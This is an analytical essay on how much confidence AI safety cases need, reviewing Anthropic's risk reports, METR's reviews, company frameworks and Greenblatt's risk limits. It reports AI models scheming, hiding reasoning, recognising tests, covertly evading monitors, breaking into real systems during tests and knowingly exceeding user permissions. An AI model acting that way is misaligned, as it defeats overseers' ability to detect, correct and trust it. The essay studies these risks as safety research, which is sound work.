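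A more basic difficulty is that every frontier AI model may fail the strict standard. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and they think justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and researchers publish relevant new findings about AI all the time, so few assessors could be sure that new information wouldn't change their minds. If every safety argument fails, the verdict no longer separates careful developers from careless ones. A supporter of the strict standard could answer that they should all fail, and that a developer who wants to go ahead anyway should have to say openly that it lacks a sound argument.

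The main danger of a grade is that a weak argument can pass as a partial success. In the coding example, over 90% of the risk of theft comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false, even though 90% would be an excellent exam mark. A developer can also raise some grades without making anything safer. Some of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an ordinary claim can often be reworded as a defeater. A developer who did this with 30 claims that already had good evidence would raise a grade of 19|20 to 49|50.

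An average can hide a fatal flaw, as the earlier examples with hazards showed, and splitting the strong claims into smaller ones can hide it further. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Graydon and Holloway's critique in which an argument rests on two claims, one at 95% confidence and one at 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If the developer splits the first claim into ten smaller ones, also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and each smaller claim would have weaker evidence. The evidence would be weaker if someone cut one series of tests into ten parts, but this is less obvious for ten hazards that engineers studied separately. Weighting claims by their share of the risk, as Bloomfield and Rushby's own averaging rule does, protects better against this problem. If the ten smaller claims together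 cover half the risk, the average stays at 72.5%. But someone has to estimate the shares, and a developer could understate the weak claim's share.

### Checking soundness first and grading afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence, and their method combines a yes-or-no verdict on soundness with a probability. They require the argument for every system to be logically sound, but accept less evidence for lower-risk systems to save money. The probability helps engineers judge how much confidence they lose by leaving out a particular test.

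Checking soundness first prevents some of the mistakes that grades allow. For instance, if the grade is calculated by multiplying the confidences in each claim, a developer can raise it by deleting an awkward claim and its evidence. The soundness check exposes this, because the remaining claims no longer guarantee the conclusion. Grading can also lead assessors to revisit the soundness check. They may have marked a claim as true without noticing that they were much less sure of it than of the others, and they can see this when they give it a low number.

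The order has a drawback when an argument fails. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case stopped before assessing confidence, so their review doesn't show how close the argument came to succeeding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes a more graded approach in a safety case that builds on DeepMind's. A table gives each defeater a status and a severity, and the paper warns readers not to treat an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail.

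One open defeater in the table is that an AI system might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with human experts would understate the risk. This is a structural problem for the argument that the system lacks dangerous abilities, but it is less serious for the whole safety case, which relies heavily on controls that would still apply if the system had those abilities. Another open defeater is that nobody has derived the 1-in-10,000 target in the top-level claim or assessed confidence in it. The table rates this defeater "moderate", but under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules the top-level claim would be unsupported until someone dealt with it.

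Assessors could keep the strict verdict and still show how close an argument is to being sound by stating how confident they would be under each answer to the open question. For the coding agent, they would report that the claim is unsupported until someone tests the monitor on coded messages, and that their confidence would be 97% if the monitor passed and 30% if it failed. A regulator could refuse permission because the claim is unsupported, and the company would know from the confidence figures that a single test might be enough to meet a 95% requirement.

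## The standards that AI companies, reviewers and regulators now apply

Several AI companies now publish arguments about the safety of their models, and outside reviewers publish verdicts on some of these arguments. Anthropic's reports since October 2025 are useful to follow because the company has rated much the same danger several times and METR has reviewed its reasoning. Anthropic describes the level of risk in words, but it doesn't state a tolerance *T* to compare that level with or give its confidence as a percentage.

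### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began, would commit sabotage. The report defines sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

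Anthropic's risk report is not called a safety case because it describes the risk as found, without arguing that the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance. This is candid, but it leaves the argument unfinished. Even a perfect demonstration that a risk is very low doesn't show that a model is safe enough until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable.

Bowman and colleagues relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably cover its tracks during such tasks, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. They were "moderately confident" that it had no such goals and that it couldn't carry out complex sabotage undetected. They didn't think this was enough, so they also went through nine ways sabotage could happen, such as hidden flaws in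 code, poisoned training data for later models, or a model copying itself to outside computers.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers, for each claim, whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed. METR called an issue "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully less certain but did not change the main conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to affect that conclusion. The final review listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic fixed many of them before publication.

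Two of the three significant issues were about deception. Training might have taught Opus 4 to pursue misaligned goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning, and the model might recognise tests without needing to reason about them. Either would weaken the evidence from monitoring and from alignment tests. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. METR's scale allows a reviewer to endorse a conclusion while recording a serious gap in the argument for it, whereas Assurance 2.0 would have required an assessor to resolve these doubts or formally accept them first.

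The review also found a factual error. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure may teach a model to hide thoughts that its trainers penalise. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

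### From "very low" to "low"

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". It sent METR a revised version three weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence in the revised version was generally clear but that further analysis would improve it in places.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document from the same month, starts its argument about sabotage with prior expectations, then turns to the results of alignment tests. The expectations come from experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. This order makes sense because the meaning of a clean test result depends heavily on those expectations.

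For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", in a report that covers its models as of 15 July.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, says that neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition. Anthropic and its reviewers have used the words loosely. In its 2025 review, METR described the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, before the August report, it wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low". A later document, on Claude Fable 5.1, describes "low rather than very low" as a change made in the August report. These statements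 don't make clear whether the company's view changed once, twice or gradually.

Anthropic has also narrowed its definition of the harm. In February, it counted "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of a catastrophe. The update on Mythos Preview and the August report both exclude honest mistakes, and the August report lists eight routes to catastrophe instead of the pilot's nine. The ratings went up despite the narrower definition, so the risk under the original definition may have risen by more than the change in the ratings suggests.

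Anthropic attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the report, it says that its arguments probably still support "very low" and that it chose "low" out of caution. As with the coding agent in the previous section, doubt about an argument adds to the overall risk even if the argument's own estimate hasn't changed. Anthropic's one-word rating seems to cover both the risk and the level of confidence. Readers would need the two stated separately to know whether better evidence or better safeguards would lower the rating.

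Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report also rated as "low" a risk that the company had rated "very low" in February. The same report disclosed that contractors had used the company's models for eleven months without bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had estimated the probability that the February rating was wrong.

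### How the August argument adds up

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm from "misaligned computations" that its safeguards fail to prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example as unethical or illegal. Scheming therefore counts as misaligned even when the model's answer looks harmless.

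The company first argues that two kinds of risk are low enough to set aside: harm by routes other than the eight it lists, and misalignment that somebody causes on purpose. It then divides the remainder into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (present across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on context. The risk from each is

$$P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{expected harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

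Anthropic rates these factors in words. The invented figures below show how the ratings combine, using the chance of a catastrophe as a proxy for expected harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Illustrative figures | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists already; low expected harm; safeguards likely to prevent it | 100% × 0.1% × 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent harm | 1% × 10% × 40% | 1 in 2,500 |
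| Unknown, depends on context | Low expected harm; safeguards likely to prevent it | 10% × 1% × 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

The total is about 1 in 1,700, and two-thirds of it comes from pervasive misalignment, although Anthropic considers that very unlikely. "Very unlikely" could also mean 5%, which would raise the total to about 1 in 450, or 0.1%, which would lower it to about 1 in 4,200. The same wording therefore allows totals that differ by a factor of nine.

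Most of these judgments also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If the models had this ability, the absence of evidence for misalignment would prove little, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, and that the risk would be 1 in 50 if it were. The overall risk then rises from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 640, and extra evidence for the other claims would hardly reduce it.

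The argument that safeguards will probably work has four steps: a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the damage. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given the steps before it, all four have a 66% chance of holding. Mowshowitz particularly doubts the third step. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

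Mowshowitz also points out that the August report rates the risk from deliberately caused misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so the overall rating couldn't be "very low". He would lean towards "medium". The arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger ones.

### A conclusion accepted without its argument

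In October, METR published its review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

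These verdicts are compatible because METR had its own reason for thinking the risk was low, which was mainly that the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In Anthropic's formula, this amounts to saying that the models might well be misaligned but couldn't yet do catastrophic damage. Most of the report is about whether misalignment exists and whether anyone would notice it, so METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it.

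METR's doubt about the methods also limits how much anyone can learn from the report. If Anthropic's process would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk really is low and 80% of the time when it is higher, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. A reader who was 90% sure that the risk was low before seeing the rating should be about 91% sure after seeing it.

METR's best guess is also a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because a best guess can be made at 60% confidence or at 95%, and METR gave no figure. The review would have satisfied a regulator who required only an independent reviewer's agreement, but not one who required 95% confidence. METR's remark about ruling out misalignment suggests that the evidence in Anthropic's report couldn't justify that much confidence.

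Limited capability is a reasonable basis for thinking a model safe. AISI relied on it for the models of 2024, and Anthropic's policy says that an argument about misalignment may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and arguments based on safeguards or alignment would have to replace it. According to METR, the evidence for safeguards and alignment was not good. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version had persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

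METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight", whereas in 2025 it had asked for additional evidence over about two months. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR has also tried a different form of assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company but beyond its control. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR's June progress report (2026) describes some of the evidence, including a chart of incidents that shows how far each agent knowingly exceeded what its user had allowed and how deceptive it was.

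The tolerance for such a report could be stated per company and per month, which suits risks that arise before a release. A company may use a model internally for months before customers see it, or never release it, as Anthropic decided for the internal model it calls Model 2. A claim about one past month is also easier to support than a claim about everything a model will ever do, but it goes out of date. By the time METR published, the assessment period had been over for about two months, and the companies may have been using stronger agents.

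### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic also assesses the risk that AI will automate or greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself. In February 2026 it rated the resulting catastrophic risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported that rating. METR objected to the company's use of survey evidence and said it had neglected the acceleration that could happen before AI fully automates research.

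Anthropic has a numerical threshold for this risk, though it measures capability and speed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress reaches double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

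Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, normal progress is a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate produces an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning and worries most about a gain of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. For the first condition, it tests whether models can find the causes of problems its researchers have already solved. It thinks a score of 85% would indicate a full replacement, and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

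In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold. METR studied the company's internal data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

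The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Under the policy, the threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic determines that it has been, but the policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that the threshold has been crossed. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would carry on as before, while one that must be 95% sure it is still below the threshold would have to act, even if both used the same definition of double speed.

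Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic must also get a full external review of any significantly redacted report that covers them. METR said that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

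### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic says that until February 2026 its policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 of the policy dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

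Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For misalignment, they must argue that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't define "strong" or "substantially", but it wants the evidence to meet a much higher standard once AI automates research, because the models might then produce much of the evidence about their own safety and could manipulate it.

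Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much a company that stays reduces the risk from the others. Suppose each of five companies adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from 5% to 4%. If it stays and its research and example reduce the risk from the other four by 30%, the total is 1% + 2.8%, or 3.8%, so staying is better. If the reduction is only 20%, the total is 4.2%, and stopping is better. The break-even point is 25%. Nobody has measured this effect, and staying might even increase the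 risk from the others, since a strong competitor can push them to hurry.

The new policy puts some limits on this reasoning. Anthropic must still assess the absolute risk and say so if it is significant, even when its contribution to the total is small. If it judges that the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When such a comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision.

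Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new version is a plan rather than a set of commitments. Because Anthropic judges what counts as a strong argument and can change the policy at any time, outsiders mainly have to trust the company. He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is in the lead.

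The policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar objection, that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier, and listed costly safety measures it had taken. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against cyberattacks.

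Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of safety, but they don't replace a rule for when it must. The old commitment had no number either, but its top-level claim was that the risk from Anthropic's models was acceptable. If the company couldn't support that claim, it had to stop or break its word. The new policy allows it to deploy a model on the claim that the benefits to the world outweigh the harms, given what others are doing. An argument for that claim can be sound even if the absolute risk is far above what most people would accept.

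### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm significantly worse, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI will release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. The framework quantifies severe harm but does not specify how low its probability must be for the risk to count as sufficiently minimized.

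The same version of the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements on grounds of marginal risk if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has shifted, announce the change to its requirements, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases of its own. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters especially for misalignment, because a model can sabotage research or copy its own weights before any customer has access to it. It can also stop a dangerous model sooner, though reviewers then have less experience of how the model behaves in use.

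Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body decides whether the argument is adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework doesn't specify a maximum probability of harm or how confident the governance body has to be.

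European rules come closer to requiring companies to set a risk tolerance. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must state in advance how it will judge whether each large-scale risk is acceptable, and justify its method. It must define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

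The code lets each company choose the value of *T*, which doesn't have to be a probability. Companies must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. A company could therefore comply with a tier such as "gives a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon". Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar method, but in theirs the company derives its capability thresholds from a limit on risk, which the code allows companies to skip. Without that limit, nobody can check whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

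None of the company frameworks described here states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research, according to the company's August report. That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but a company can choose how much risk to tolerate without knowing how large the risk is.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, criticises company frameworks for implying an unreasonable degree of confidence. A framework can imply this even if it contains no percentages, because a company that waits for a capability threshold before adding safeguards has to trust that it listed the right dangers, that its tests will reveal them in time, and that the safeguards will work. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent,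 is only 73% sure of all three. If failure could mean extinction, even 99% confidence in all three together would fall far short of the limits that Russell and others have proposed.

Companies could reply that they don't claim such confidence. In its policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on misalignment, but can't guarantee this for a technology that may learn to detect and manipulate tests. This admission makes Anthropic's statements about risk more credible, but it doesn't answer MIRI's objection, because the company continues to build stronger models while unsure.

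## How the highest covered capability level moves with the standard

The covered level is the highest capability level with a sound safety argument. It depends on the risk tolerance *T* and the required confidence *c*. Nobody has published risk estimates for a whole range of AI capability levels, so the covered level of real systems can't be calculated. A toy model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how far the covered level can move when only the standard changes.

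### A toy model

Suppose capability levels are numbered upwards from 0. An assessor's median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million at level 0 and grows tenfold with each level, so at level *k* it is 10^(−6+*k*). At level 3, it is 1 in 1,000. The assessor is also uncertain by a factor of ten, which is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. At level 3, the assessor therefore thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

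To be confident that the risk is within tolerance, the assessor needs the tolerance to be some distance above the median. That distance is *z* standard deviations, where *z* is 0 for 50% confidence, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. One standard deviation is a factor of ten, which is also the difference between one level and the next, so the highest covered level *k\** is

$$k^* = \log_{10} T + 6 - z$$

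With a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives −2 + 6 − 1.64, or about 2.4.

| Risk tolerance | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.25% | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 | none |
| 1 in 100 million | none | none | none |

The AI systems and the evidence are the same in every cell. The last row uses the looser of Stuart Russell's limits for extinction, and it covers no systems because even the weakest has a median risk 100 times the limit.

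Making the tolerance ten times stricter lowers the covered level by one. Raising the confidence from 50% to 95% lowers it by 1.6, the same as making the tolerance 44 times stricter. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a standard that limits risk but sets no minimum confidence. Under such a standard, the covered level in this model could vary by more than two levels, depending on whether the reviewer wants 50% or 99% confidence.

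A regulator could also compare the tolerance with the mean risk, as the American nuclear regulator does for reactors. In this model, the mean is about 12 times the median, so with a 1% tolerance the highest covered level would be about 2.9, between the results for 50% and 95% confidence.

#### More uncertainty at higher levels

The model so far assumes that people understand very capable systems as well as weak ones. Suppose instead that the standard deviation is one factor of ten at level 0 and grows by a quarter of that with each level. The formula becomes

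$$k^* = \frac{\log_{10} T + 6 - z}{1 + z/4}$$

With a 1% tolerance, the covered level stays at 4.0 for 50% confidence but falls from 2.4 to 1.7 for 95% and from 1.7 to 1.1 for 99%. Relaxing the tolerance also helps less. At 95% confidence, making it ten times looser now adds 0.7 of a level instead of a whole one.

Research can raise the highest covered capability level by reducing uncertainty, even if it doesn't make any system safer. In the original model, halving the standard deviation raises the covered level from 2.4 to 3.2 at 95% confidence and a 1% tolerance. At 50% confidence it makes no difference, because the covered level then depends only on the median. A regulator who asks only for a best guess therefore gives developers no credit for better measurement.

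#### A chance that the whole argument is wrong

The argument might be flawed, which adds to the risk in the way described earlier for particle colliders. Suppose that at every level there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if there is one. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk at each level. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 or stricter then covers no level, however confident the assessor is about the rest. The highest covered level drops less at looser tolerances. At 95% confidence, it falls from 1.8 to 1.5 for a tolerance of 0.25%, and from 2.4 to 2.3 for a tolerance of 1%.

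A fixed addition of 10% is too high for weak systems, since a flawed argument about a spellchecker is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. It may be too low for systems near the top of the scale.

### Greenblatt's 0.25% limit

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety and security group Redwood Research, made the fullest attempt to apply such a standard to a real forecast. In January 2025, he asked whether AI companies would manage to write "high-assurance" safety cases for very powerful systems. He suggested that such a case might have to show that the company causes less than 0.25% total existential risk over its lifetime, including indirect risks such as a model sabotaging important work or someone stealing its weights.

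Greenblatt thought companies had less than a 20% chance of making a successful safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work a person can do remotely, if they built and used it within four years. The safety case would also have to cover any earlier systems that helped build it and were dangerous enough to matter.

#### Where the 0.25% comes from

The figure is Greenblatt's guess at the point where further delay stops being worthwhile. He estimated roughly how much risk people with typical moral views would accept if no outside pressure forced them to hurry, giving extra weight to people in developed countries.

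Delay does harm because people die waiting for technology that might have saved them. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries. Society could also collapse in the meantime for reasons other than AI. Greenblatt weighed these harms against the deaths an AI catastrophe would cause (on average, he thought, a bit less than half of humanity), the loss of human control over the future, and the disruption AI would bring.

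He didn't give a formula for weighing these. A crude one would count only deaths and assume that a year's delay removes the AI risk, while AI, once built, prevents all other deaths. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity, a 1.4% risk of it leads to as many expected deaths as the delay, because half of 1.4% is 0.7%, the share of people who die in a year. Counting only people under 50, at the death rate for developed countries, lowers the break-even risk to 0.4%. Any weight on human control of the future lowers both figures. So 0.25% and 1% are both reasonable answers, and Greenblatt said he had some sympathy for 1%.

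He would prefer a permanent budget of 0.25% for the whole industry to a separate limit for each company. Companies could trade shares of the budget like pollution permits. Until such a budget exists, a company could estimate its share of the industry and limit itself to the same share of the 0.25%. A company with a fifth of the industry would get 0.05%. In the toy model, at 95% confidence, that lowers its covered level from 1.8 to 1.1.

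#### Why he expected companies to fall short

One obstacle is the theft of model weights. A company would need to protect them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity.

The other obstacle is scheming. He thought existing kinds of evidence, such as behavioural tests and experiments with deliberately misaligned models, could hardly rule it out. If all of this evidence turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%, but he saw only a 15% chance of getting evidence that good.

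A company could reduce the risk further through control, meaning safeguards that work even if the model is scheming. Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that a company could not cut the risk tenfold this way without becoming uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it could not even cut it fourfold.

On fairly optimistic assumptions, he estimated that earlier AI systems could contribute six extra years of work to the research. But five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need a safety case showing that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

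### From a 3% chance of scheming to 0.25%

Even after favourable evidence, then, a company would have to get from 3% to 0.25%, and Greenblatt said this needed a further likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of safety. The exact calculation uses odds. A 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97, and a 0.25% chance is odds of 1 to 399, so the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of

$$\frac{3/97}{1/399} \approx 12.3$$

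which is close to his figure. For a limit of 1%, the factor is only about 3. For a limit of 5%, the company needs nothing further, since 3% is already below it. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Chance of scheming after the first evidence | Needed for 0.25% | Needed for 1% | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 to 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 | nothing |
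| 10% | 44 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 25% | 133 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

Control can also reduce the risk enough to meet the 1% limit. A fourfold reduction would bring it from 3% down to 0.75%, and Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that such a reduction is feasible. Even a tenfold reduction would leave 0.3%, just above the stricter limit.

These figures assume that every scheming model causes a catastrophe, which is pessimistic, and that scheming can use up the entire limit, which is optimistic. If half of the 0.25% must be reserved for theft and other dangers, the factor needed for scheming doubles to about 25. Theft also makes a 5% limit harder to meet than the table suggests. Greenblatt considered safety cases for 5% more viable, but thought they would probably require the same very strong security, which companies were unlikely to have in time. He said his other arguments still applied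 to limits of 1% and 5%, but with less force.

#### The burden of proof at 25% and 50%

Greenblatt doubted that looser limits would change much in practice. He thought companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were causing a 5% existential risk every year. A limit of 25% or 50% might affect some of them, but only if the evidence indicated that the risk was above the limit, rather than merely failing to show that it was below.

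In the toy model, reversing the burden of proof matters more than most changes in the risk tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, a company that must be 95% sure the risk is below 1% stops at level 2.4. A company that stops only when it is 95% sure the risk is above 1% continues to level 5.6, where the median risk is 44%.

#### Whose estimates these are

Because so much depends on the prior, Greenblatt specified that he meant the estimates of safety researchers whom AI companies and governments respect and with whom he expected to roughly agree. His examples were Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving of its British counterpart. He thought even experts two to four times more optimistic than him wouldn't expect to confidently rule out scheming.

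A fourfold difference would still matter a great deal for meeting the limits. If the 3% became 0.75%, a company would need only a threefold reduction to reach 0.25%, and the 1% limit would require nothing more on scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives one reason for a lower prior. When a model reasons briefly, it draws on patterns from human text, where a helpful character who works hard at maths problems is very unlikely to be a secret schemer. The same weights produce its long reasoning, so its character will probably be similar when it reasons at length, unless training pushes strongly towards something worse.

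Someone who distrusts the whole exercise could start from a much higher probability, such as 25%. Getting from there to 0.25% requires evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of over 130, and no single kind of evidence that Greenblatt discussed comes near that.

### How the estimates have changed since

Greenblatt's later figures are for the risk of an AI takeover, so they don't directly revise his estimate of under 20% for safety cases. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) compares five scenarios, with takeover risk ranging from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, which has almost no dedicated safety effort. The 7% assumes political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Even his most favourable scenario is therefore above a 5% limit, although the 7% is for the whole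 world and his 0.25% was for one company.

In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at about 35% or 40%. He also wrote in 2026 that he had come to think misalignment was technically easier to handle at a given capability level than he had expected, but that AI companies and the rest of the world were handling it worse. If the model assumes that developers use the available safeguards, only the first change would raise the covered level. The second makes developers more likely to build systems above that level.

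Other people have changed their risk estimates in different directions. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, about a sevenfold reduction. If an assessor reduced the estimated risk at every level by the same factor, the covered level in the toy model would rise by 0.8 with no change in the standard.

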